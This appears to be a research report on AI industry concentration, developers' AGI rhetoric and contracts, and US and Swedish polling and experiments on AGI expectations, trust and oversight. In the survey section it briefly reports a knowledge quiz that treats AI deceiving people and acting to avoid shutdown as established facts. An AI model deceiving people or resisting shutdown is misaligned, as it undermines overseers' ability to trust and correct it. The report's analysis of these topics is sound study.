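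Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) is the most detailed source on each developer's share of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures are not independent. They cover what companies spend to use models through an API, the interface that connects a model to their own software.

| Developer | Share in 2025 (percent) | Share in 2026 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 31 |
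| Google | 21 | 9 |

On these figures, the HHI rose from roughly 2,800 to 4,100, far into the "highly concentrated" band. Yet control of inputs evidently doesn't guarantee customers, since Google lost more than half of its share in a year despite having its own chips and one of the two largest chatbot audiences.

The market looks less concentrated when measured by usage rather than spending. Menlo finds that open-source models (in practice, mostly open-weight ones) account for 19 percent of usage, up from 11 percent, but only 4 percent of spending. If both percentages describe the same customers, a unit of open-model use costs less than a fifth as much as a unit of closed-model use ((4/19) / (96/81) = 0.18).

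Spending may be concentrated because most of it goes on programming, where a slightly better model can save an expensive engineer's time. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Customer service's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects customer service teams to favour cheap, fast models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. If so, spending may spread to more developers even if only a few build the most advanced models.

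### How the predictions have fared

The prediction that rising training costs will drive developers out of frontier AI has not had a fair test, because costs have not outgrown revenue. Menlo estimates that each dollar spent on training brings in $1.70 and that companies' spending on AI in use rose 5.4-fold in a year. Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI has grown more slowly. A better test would be a period when revenue growth slowed while commitments to buy compute remained. In Kharazian's October figures, spending on tokens rose only 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic in a month. This suggests such a slowdown could happen, though one month in one sample is weak evidence.

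The scaling prediction is right about which developers are in the leading group but wrong about how they rank within it. Companies in that group also earn more revenue than their test scores alone would suggest. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, though one of them may be only a few months behind in capability.

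The evidence so far mostly suggests that the leading developers aren't pulling steadily further ahead. Open-weight models have fallen perhaps a month further behind closed ones, the best closed models have stayed close together, and Google's share of business spending fell despite its huge audience. But the loop in which AI speeds up AI research may be too recent to show in these figures. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has been doubling roughly every month. Any resulting lead would appear first in unreleased models. Interconnects expects closed labs to gain an advantage by training models directly on feedback from users, which is hard to collect for developers who only publish weights.

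Market data can't show whether researchers move to employers with more compute. Testing that would require knowing when individual researchers changed jobs and when their old and new employers gained chips.

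## Text analysis: how AI developers speak about AGI

Investors, researchers and governments may respond to AI developers' promises as well as to their chips and sales. Several leading developers promise AGI, but they define it differently. The table lists wordings that *Pathways to AGI* collects from four of them.

| Developer | Term | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | Systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
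| Google DeepMind | AGI | AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" |
| Microsoft (Mustafa Suleyman) | AGI | AI that can "match human performance at all tasks" |
| Anthropic (co-founder Ben Mann) | Transformative AI | AI that employers would unknowingly hire for half of all jobs, weighted by money |

A system that could do every desk job but couldn't repair a leaking pipe would meet Google DeepMind's standard but not Microsoft's. Whether it met OpenAI's would depend on how much of the economy's value comes from desk work. Under Mann's test, an AI can pass by doing a minority of jobs. Suppose a company employs 20 engineers at $200,000 each and 80 clerks at $50,000 each. Each group is paid $4 million in total, so an AI that could get hired for the engineers' jobs would reach the 50 percent mark while covering a fifth of the staff.

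Dario Amodei uses the term "powerful AI". According to Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), he said in January 2026 that AI better than Nobel Prize winners in fields such as biology, programming and mathematics would probably arrive within one to two years. Yet Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, because Claude codes about as well as Anthropic's best engineers.

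*Pathways to AGI* calls companies' definitions of AGI political instruments that draw attention to certain abilities and legitimise each company's business model. The claim about business models fits OpenAI's definition poorly, because OpenAI published it in 2018 and a year later still said building a product "would mean changing our focus".

### AGI in missions, advertisements and investor documents

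OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reports that the company changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings and, in the 2025 form, removed the last reference to safety. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote of giving everyone a personal AGI. That month OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Altman published his vision of a post-AGI economy and plans for the proceeds on the same day, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026).

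Some of what OpenAI publishes does not centre on AGI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes a 2025 product description that compares using OpenAI's AI to "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Microsoft's investment had "building beneficial AGI" in its title, but its April 2026 announcement about the same partnership mentions data centres, chips and cybersecurity without mentioning AGI.

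In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies need before they can sell shares to the public. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, however, so the section's length is a poor measure of alarm.

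In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the same filing plays down the danger, because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. He identifies its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### Contract terms that depended on AGI

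For several years, a declaration of AGI would also have had legal consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system that made great scientific discoveries but little money would not have counted. Declaring AGI early would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights, so Microsoft had an interest in a later declaration. In October 2025, the companies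 agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI.

The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude from this wording that AGI no longer has any contractual effect.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI may contain a different kind of AGI term. Before the companies signed, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. The technology news site GeekWire later examined the filings and found that Amazon can invest the $35 billion whenever it likes, but can be obliged to do so by a listing or a second event, which the companies have redacted.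 The obligation expires at the end of 2028.

Altman said at the time, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This rules out only deals that end at AGI. The hidden milestone would instead trigger a payment, so it could still be AGI, although some took his statement as a denial.

### Persuasion in two essays

Barkett examines how Altman, in *The Intelligence Age*, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, try to persuade their readers. Altman's essay has about 1,000 words and sounds like a prophecy, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and sounds like a scientific argument. Barkett nevertheless finds four rhetorical moves in both.

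| Move | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | The author rejects grandiose talk about AI, then makes grandiose predictions | Amodei dislikes leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts a doubled human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalisation | AGI appears as the next stage of history, not as a choice | Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next |
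| Qualified acknowledgement | The author admits a risk and at once offers reassurance | Altman accepts that jobs will change, then observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter |
| Implicit indispensability | The company seems essential although the author barely mentions it | Amodei names Anthropic only twice and writes of what "we" can achieve |

Because rival companies have reasons to sound different, Barkett infers that the similarity comes at least partly from their shared position, since both need public authority for a technology that few outsiders understand. Barkett accepts that the essays are also ordinary signals, with talk of inevitability supporting the share price and humanitarian language keeping regulators friendly. But Barkett thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the essays also help create the role of humanity's steward, which the executives then speak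 from.

Two texts can't support much of a conclusion about a whole industry. Barkett chose them because they belong to the same genre, so the genre may explain their similarity, and the analysis doesn't compare them with texts from a company in a different position. The categories also overlap. Barkett's example of self-exemption in Altman's essay is a brief admission of risk followed by optimism, which could equally be classed as qualified acknowledgement. Barkett treats even Amodei's disclaimers as a way of gaining authority, so it is unclear what Amodei could have written that would have counted against the analysis. A stronger test would be to have several people classify unlabelled essays by executives from many industries and check whether they agree.

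### Developers' language in the Senate and the press

Leach looked for similar ideas in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for 15 hours in total. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines by theme and found three common frames.

The first claim is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that "current systems aren't yet capable" of this. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

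The second frame is inevitability. William Dally of Nvidia said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach calls the third frame *AI nationalism*, the belief that American companies build American values into AI and that heavy regulation would be un-American or help China.

These examples show that senators and companies shared a vocabulary, but not that the senators got it from the companies. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally used it at the third. The largest claim about benefits came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed a call for a pause. He valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

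Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings, the paper lists eight as industry only and two as both industry and academia. Three of the eight ran smaller companies and spoke about election deepfakes. Leach gives examples of each frame but doesn't count how often each appeared.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts. Their software represented words as points in space, placing words used in similar contexts close together, and identified clusters of related words as topics. They also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who were interviewed in both years.

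Researchers found three main debates about AI. The first is about method, and whether AI follows rules that people write or develops abilities as developers add compute. The second is about mind, and whether AI is a tool or something more like a person. The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Speakers can frame the same fact differently. An entrepreneur might connect AI chips with a new industrial revolution, while a critic connects them with fear.

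The study provides little direct evidence about AGI-centred messages. None of the topics in the published selection is labelled AGI, and the closest is a Twitter topic that groups "singularity" with "utopia" and "wipe out". The tweets end in April 2023. Anthis and colleagues recruited interviewees through LinkedIn events, and most were managers, data scientists, researchers or engineers with no role in setting a frontier developer's message.

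### Whether promises of AGI concentrate resources

If promises of AGI attract money, staff and political support, as the sociology of expectations suggests, they could increase concentration. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, is among those that link talk of AGI to these companies' power. Leach quotes its researchers as saying that nearly every AI start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for compute. If so, much of the money start-ups raise by promising AGI goes to these three companies.

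A large enough promised prize can also make ordinary caution seem unreasonable. Russell's figure of $14 quadrillion is more than 200 times the value of the American stock market. A one-in-a-million chance of winning that much would be worth $14 billion, slightly more than Microsoft's entire $13 billion commitment to OpenAI.

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, looks like the best case for the argument. OpenAI needed "a lot of capital for computational power" and had chosen not to build a product, so Microsoft was paying for what it expected OpenAI to develop, though not necessarily AGI. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its rights once OpenAI reached AGI, so its licence covered what OpenAI invented before then. The promise of AGI may have mattered more to the researchers who joined OpenAI than to Microsoft, its largest investor.

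By 2026, revenue was a strong alternative to AGI framing as an explanation for investment. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports an 80-fold annualised increase in Anthropic's revenue and quotes OpenAI's finance chief on a "vertical wall of demand". Anthropic's valuation overtook OpenAI's that year, although OpenAI has AGI in its mission and Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". This suggests that investors paid more attention to sales than to the term "AGI", but "powerful AI" describes much the same promise.

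The effects of revenue and promises on investment are also hard to separate, because investors pay for expected future revenue. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so investors were mostly funding what it would do next. An investor who expects AI to do most office work will pay far more for a stake in a company with the same sales than an investor who expects a good coding tool. To isolate the effect of AGI talk, researchers would need to compare companies with similar sales but different messages, and there are too few frontier developers to do this well.

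Even if promises of AGI bring in money, they increase concentration only if the leading developers gain more from them than other developers do. Newcomers such as Ineffable Intelligence have also raised large sums, and another newcomer, Safe Superintelligence, is named after what it promises to build.

Political support is less dependable than money. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Staff who join for the mission can also turn against their employers. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of leading researchers has repeatedly and publicly opposed company strategy, and that the companies will need these researchers to accept any deal they strike.

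### Sincerity, accuracy and warning

Developers may also mean what they say. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" users and that the companies' governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A company that wanted only money and freedom from regulation would have little reason to invite scrutiny. But a warning can also advertise a product's power, and Amodei called AI a "glittering prize" in the same essay.

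Some of the promises have also proved accurate. In November 2026, Anthropic made a breakthrough on what people in the industry called a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics, despite Leach's claim that the technology would never live up to the hype. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude was already writing over 90 percent of its code in September. The promises about cancer and climate change remain unfulfilled. But if developers are broadly right about what is coming, AGI-centred messages give investors useful information, and the leading companies would attract investment even if their executives said nothing.

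Such messages can also help governments prepare. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that autonomous systems could make decisions people no longer understand or control. A warning is more convincing when the company acts on it, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. That position could still be sincere, because in Gan's model of the race, a company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a binding rule would.

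### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument in November 2026 showed how far developers disagree about what should happen after superintelligence arrives. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and on Amodei's public remarks. In February, for example, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

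Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Elon Musk, by contrast, has long expected superintelligence to reduce humans to something like "pet Labradors".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they praised human control while building much the same products. Axios, which had published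 Mills's article, stood by it.

Amodei's distinction fits some of the quoted remarks better than others. It is consistent with his earlier statement that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge". But in *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". That is closer to governing than to driving a car, even though he suggested that the AI's choices could derive from human values. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Some decisions also fit both categories. For example, an AI that chooses which patient gets a kidney completes a task and applies a rule about whose life takes priority.

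The disagreement only loosely followed company lines. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with Amodei's complaint about slogans. Altman's position on human control is also close to what Amodei stated in his reply. The sharper difference was over whether the phrase "human control" describes anything a company does differently.

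## Surveys: what the public expects and whom it trusts

Executives' talk of AGI can shift public opinion only if people understand it, and many may not know the term. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, an early American poll, found that three in five adults had seen, heard or read at least something about artificial general intelligence, although two in three had never used an AI tool. That figure may overstate familiarity, since people who have heard of AI may assume that AGI is the same thing. YouGov (2026) tested knowledge of another term and found that only 34 percent of Americans, and only 41 percent of daily AI users, could identify "LLM" (large language model, the kind behind chatbots). No pollster seems to have published a similar test for AGI.

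In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96 percent of adults had heard of AI, and 48 percent had heard a lot about it. How much people say they know about AI depends on the answers a pollster offers. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68 percent called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable, up from 60 percent in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) offered "a great deal", "a good amount", "just some" and "hardly anything", and 45 percent chose one of the first two, down from 47 percent in 2025.

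### How surveys describe AGI

Pollsters usually describe the technology rather than just calling it AGI, so their description serves as the definition. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports an early American forecast of this kind. Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, compared Americans' views in 2021 and 2023. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed Swedes in 2024. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the consultancy Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

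| Survey | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human |
| Jones and Skiena | Any intellectual task a human can do |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | All types of jobs as well as humans, using computers or robots |
| Bryson Gillette ("Expert-level AI") | A wide range of tasks as well as skilled experts, working independently |

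A system limited to desk work could meet some of these descriptions and fail others, so forecasts from these surveys can't be put on one timeline. The companies' own definitions of AGI differ in the same way.

### When people expect it

Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey online or on paper, and 1,026 answered. The researchers asked whether AI would bring about six developments and, if so, when. Very significant medical advances were by far the most widely expected, at 82.6 percent. The fewest respondents, 28.4 percent, expected computers or robots that could do all jobs as well as people.

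In the paper's table, the most common answer among people who expected AGI was that it would arrive in 6 to 10 years, chosen by 8.3 percent of all respondents, compared with 5.4 percent for more than 20 years. Nearly half of those who expected AGI thought it would come within ten years. The paper's abstract puts the expected arrival of AGI more than 20 years away, but in the table that was the most common answer only for superintelligent machines beyond human control.

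Oddly, more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9 percent) than AI that could do every job. Some may have rejected the idea of AI doing every job because they couldn't imagine a robot nurse or plumber. Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Fors Connolly and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50 percent for the automation of every occupation until 2116.

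The Swedish team also used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. It produced three groups:

- Optimists (46.7 percent) mostly expected medical advances and better living standards, and few expected serious harm.
- Ambivalent respondents (42.2 percent) mostly expected medical advances too, but also mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence.
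- Sceptics (11.2 percent) expected little of either kind. Only a third of them expected even the medical advances.

The researchers did not use the question about AI doing all jobs to form these groups, because they considered that outcome neither good nor bad. The groups therefore reflect hopes and fears about AI in general, and someone classed as an optimist may not expect AGI.

Americans in the Bryson Gillette poll expected advanced AI much sooner. According to the Future of Life Institute, 49 percent thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and the same share expected "Superhuman AI" within five. Part of the difference from Sweden may come from the country, the later date and the less demanding description. But the poll told people that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within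 months or even weeks. Because respondents read this AGI-centred message before they gave a date, their answers may not show what they would have expected without it.

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, got a similarly early forecast. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a median forecast of two years until AGI from a supplementary survey of 1,099 Americans in mid-2023. The survey repeatedly showed respondents definitions of terms such as "sentience" and "large language models", but the paper does not list AGI among them, so whether the forecast came true in 2025 depends on what each respondent took AGI to mean.

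### Experts and the public

Experts expect more good from AI than the public does. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, quotes an April 2025 Pew comparison in which 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The figures for health care were 84 and 44 percent. Experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it, so the gap doesn't show that the public is misinformed.

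Bryson Gillette's survey seems to point the other way. It scored people on their knowledge of what AI could already do, and those with high scores worried more. For example, 79 percent of them thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. However, the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI were more likely to get these right, so the score partly measures fear. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high 46 percent favoured unrestricted development.

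### Trust in companies, government and the technology

Polls about "trust in AI" measure different attitudes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in September about the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about businesses that use AI, which could include a bank or a supermarket. A February poll by YouGov (2026) asked about AI itself, and a May poll by CBS News (2026) asked whether government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately.

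| Object of trust | Trusting answers | Percent of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | "A lot" or "some" trust | 24 |
| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | "A lot" or "some" trust | 27 |
| Government policy on AI | "Certainly" or "probably" will ensure appropriate use | 32 |
| AI itself | At least "a fair amount" of trust | 35 |

Trust is low in every row, but the order of the rows means little because the questions and answer options differ. How strongly people distrust AI companies' leaders is more informative. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent of respondents had no trust in them at all and only 3 percent had a lot.

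Trust in government depends heavily on party. With a Republican president in office, 52 percent of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats told CBS News that policy would keep AI use appropriate. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Low trust in government doesn't make people want less regulation, and some may want stricter rules because they think current officials are too lenient.

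These are American figures, and other countries can differ a lot. Stanford HAI finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### Corporate power

In the CBS News poll, 78 percent thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power. But 71 percent thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 percent believed both (78 + 71 − 100). Many people who were suspicious of the companies' motives still expected benefits.

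Bryson Gillette came closer to asking about concentration. It listed possible risks and asked whether each was a good reason not to develop the technology. 63 percent said a "massive concentration of wealth and power" was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 65 percent said the same about superhuman AI and the risk of power concentrating in whoever creates it. The other risks on the lists all scored about as high, between 59 and 66 percent, so people may have been reacting to any alarming item in much the same way.

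Neither poll included a question on whether it matters that only a few companies build the leading models. Someone could answer yes to the CBS question and still prefer five such companies to fifty. Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, and technology companies ranked fourth.

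### Support for oversight

The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. The question gave no details of how such a switch would work, who would control it or what it would cost. Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and weighting the results by age, education and past vote can't fully correct for that self-selection.

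The institute deserves credit for testing several wordings. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent, for national-security testing, to 78 percent, for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Support for a ban varied much more:

| Choice offered | Support for the ban (percent) | Support for the alternative (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63 | 17 |
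| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21 | 66 |

A campaigner could accurately report either that most voters preferred a ban or that only a fifth did. The ban would also last only until research proved the systems safe, which a short headline might leave out. The institute also sometimes overstates its results. It claims in one heading that every oversight measure tested had at least 65 percent support among Republicans, but government-led safety standards had 61 percent.

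Support for oversight remains high when other pollsters mention a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 percent would keep rules on safety and data security even if development slowed. Neither poll mentioned other drawbacks, such as higher prices or possibly losing ground to China.

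People are more divided over stopping development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred that companies slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults in an October poll said AI was developing too fast and 27 percent said the pace was about right. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in a poll later that month opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

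### Whether opinion moved with AGI announcements

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes the most detailed record of change. Since April 2024, an automated system has asked 11 Americans a day, recruited through a paid survey platform, whether they support further development of AI. Jones scores the seven possible answers from −3 to +3. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the 30 days to the end of May 2026, which is still slightly in favour.

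Jones fitted two straight lines to the series and found that support rose by about 0.41 points a year until around 18 April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. The turning point has a standard error of 19 days, so it could plausibly lie between mid-March and late May. Less frequent surveys also show opinion souring after 2025. In Gallup's, for example, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

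An AGI announcement near the turning point in support would be weak evidence that the announcement caused the change. If companies make one such announcement a month, two or three will fall within any window of two or three months, whatever caused the change. The best-known AGI essays, by Altman and Amodei, appeared in late 2024, when support was still rising.

Eleven people a day are also too few to detect the effect of most single announcements. The difference between men and women in Jones's data implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the margin of error for one day is roughly one point. Comparing the two weeks before an announcement with the two weeks after it would reliably detect only shifts of nearly 0.4 points or more, and a shift of 0.4 points is about 70 percent of the decline over two years.

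Even a sharp change in opinion right after an announcement wouldn't show that the AGI framing caused it. A company may release a new model the same day, and people may react to what it can do. News about layoffs or electricity bills may arrive the same week. The odds that Jones's respondents mentioned water or electricity when explaining their views rose about 6.5-fold a year. Party politics matters too, as Republicans' support has exceeded Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the election. Companies may also change their message because opinion has already moved. Experiments can separate these causes by showing a message to one random group and withholding it from another.

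Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In June, Altman wrote of giving everyone a personal AGI, but by September the figure had little changed, at 53 percent. The small change doesn't prove that AGI messages had no effect, because hopeful promises and alarming warnings could have cancelled each other out.

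## Experiments on expectations and policy views

In March 2026, the White House AI adviser David Sacks complained that AI chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Dario Amodei disagreed in August, blaming the public's negative view of AI on "a crisis of trust" rather than any one executive, Fortune (2026) reports. Researchers have run several experiments using forecasts and warnings similar to the executives'.

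### Job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing an AGI-centred message. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that respondents were then asked when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, how confident they were in those predictions, and how much they worried about losing work. They were also asked about policies such as retraining, limits on automation, funding for AI research and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

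*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, limits on automation or a basic income. The three messages together modestly increased concern about technological unemployment but had no effect on policy preferences.

UC Merced's press summary is confusing on this point. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later says that only the 2060 message significantly raised this worry. The abstract supports the later statement. Hearing any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned, but an earlier date did not add to the concern.

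These results do not establish that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. If all three messages raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), each would have roughly a 40 percent chance of differing significantly from the control group, given about 610 people per group. One significant result out of three would then be unremarkable, even if the date made no difference. Menon and Zhang could also have missed effects of that size on policy views.

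### Whether people believed the near dates

Menon and Zhang suggest, plausibly, that a forecast of 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. A nurse who read in March 2024 that AI might replace nurses by 2026 may not have believed it. But the researchers did not test how credible people found the forecasts, and chance could explain the pattern equally well.

Americans seem willing to accept early dates for the technology itself, as about half did in the Future of Life Institute's poll. Someone can believe such a date and still expect to keep their job, perhaps because they think employers will be slow to adopt the technology. Others may have already expected AI that soon, so the message gave them no new information. Disbelief and prior agreement would both leave people's predictions unchanged, so to distinguish the two, the experimenters would have needed to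 ask people how likely they found the forecast.

Menon and Zhang provide good evidence that a short forecast does little to make people want a basic income. Their evidence is much weaker on what people would want if they became convinced that AI was about to take their jobs, because the messages convinced few people of that.

Zhang had similar results in three earlier experiments, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), in which warnings about workplace automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. More personal information may have more effect. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, which changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found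 that telling Americans and Germans about scientific findings on automation reduced their concerns about it, though the response depended on what they already believed.

### Job forecasts, the economy and savings

For *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. One group read that generative AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs, and another read that it could replace 47 percent. The researchers measured beliefs before and after the message to check whether it had changed them.

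People in both countries revised their forecasts after reading these figures. Because the researchers assigned the figures at random, they could estimate how beliefs about jobs affect other expectations. Suppose the 47 percent group then expects AI to replace 10 percentage points more jobs than the other group, and also expects inflation to be 0.2 points higher. If the figures affect inflation forecasts only through beliefs about jobs, then every 10 points of expected job replacement adds 0.2 points to expected inflation.

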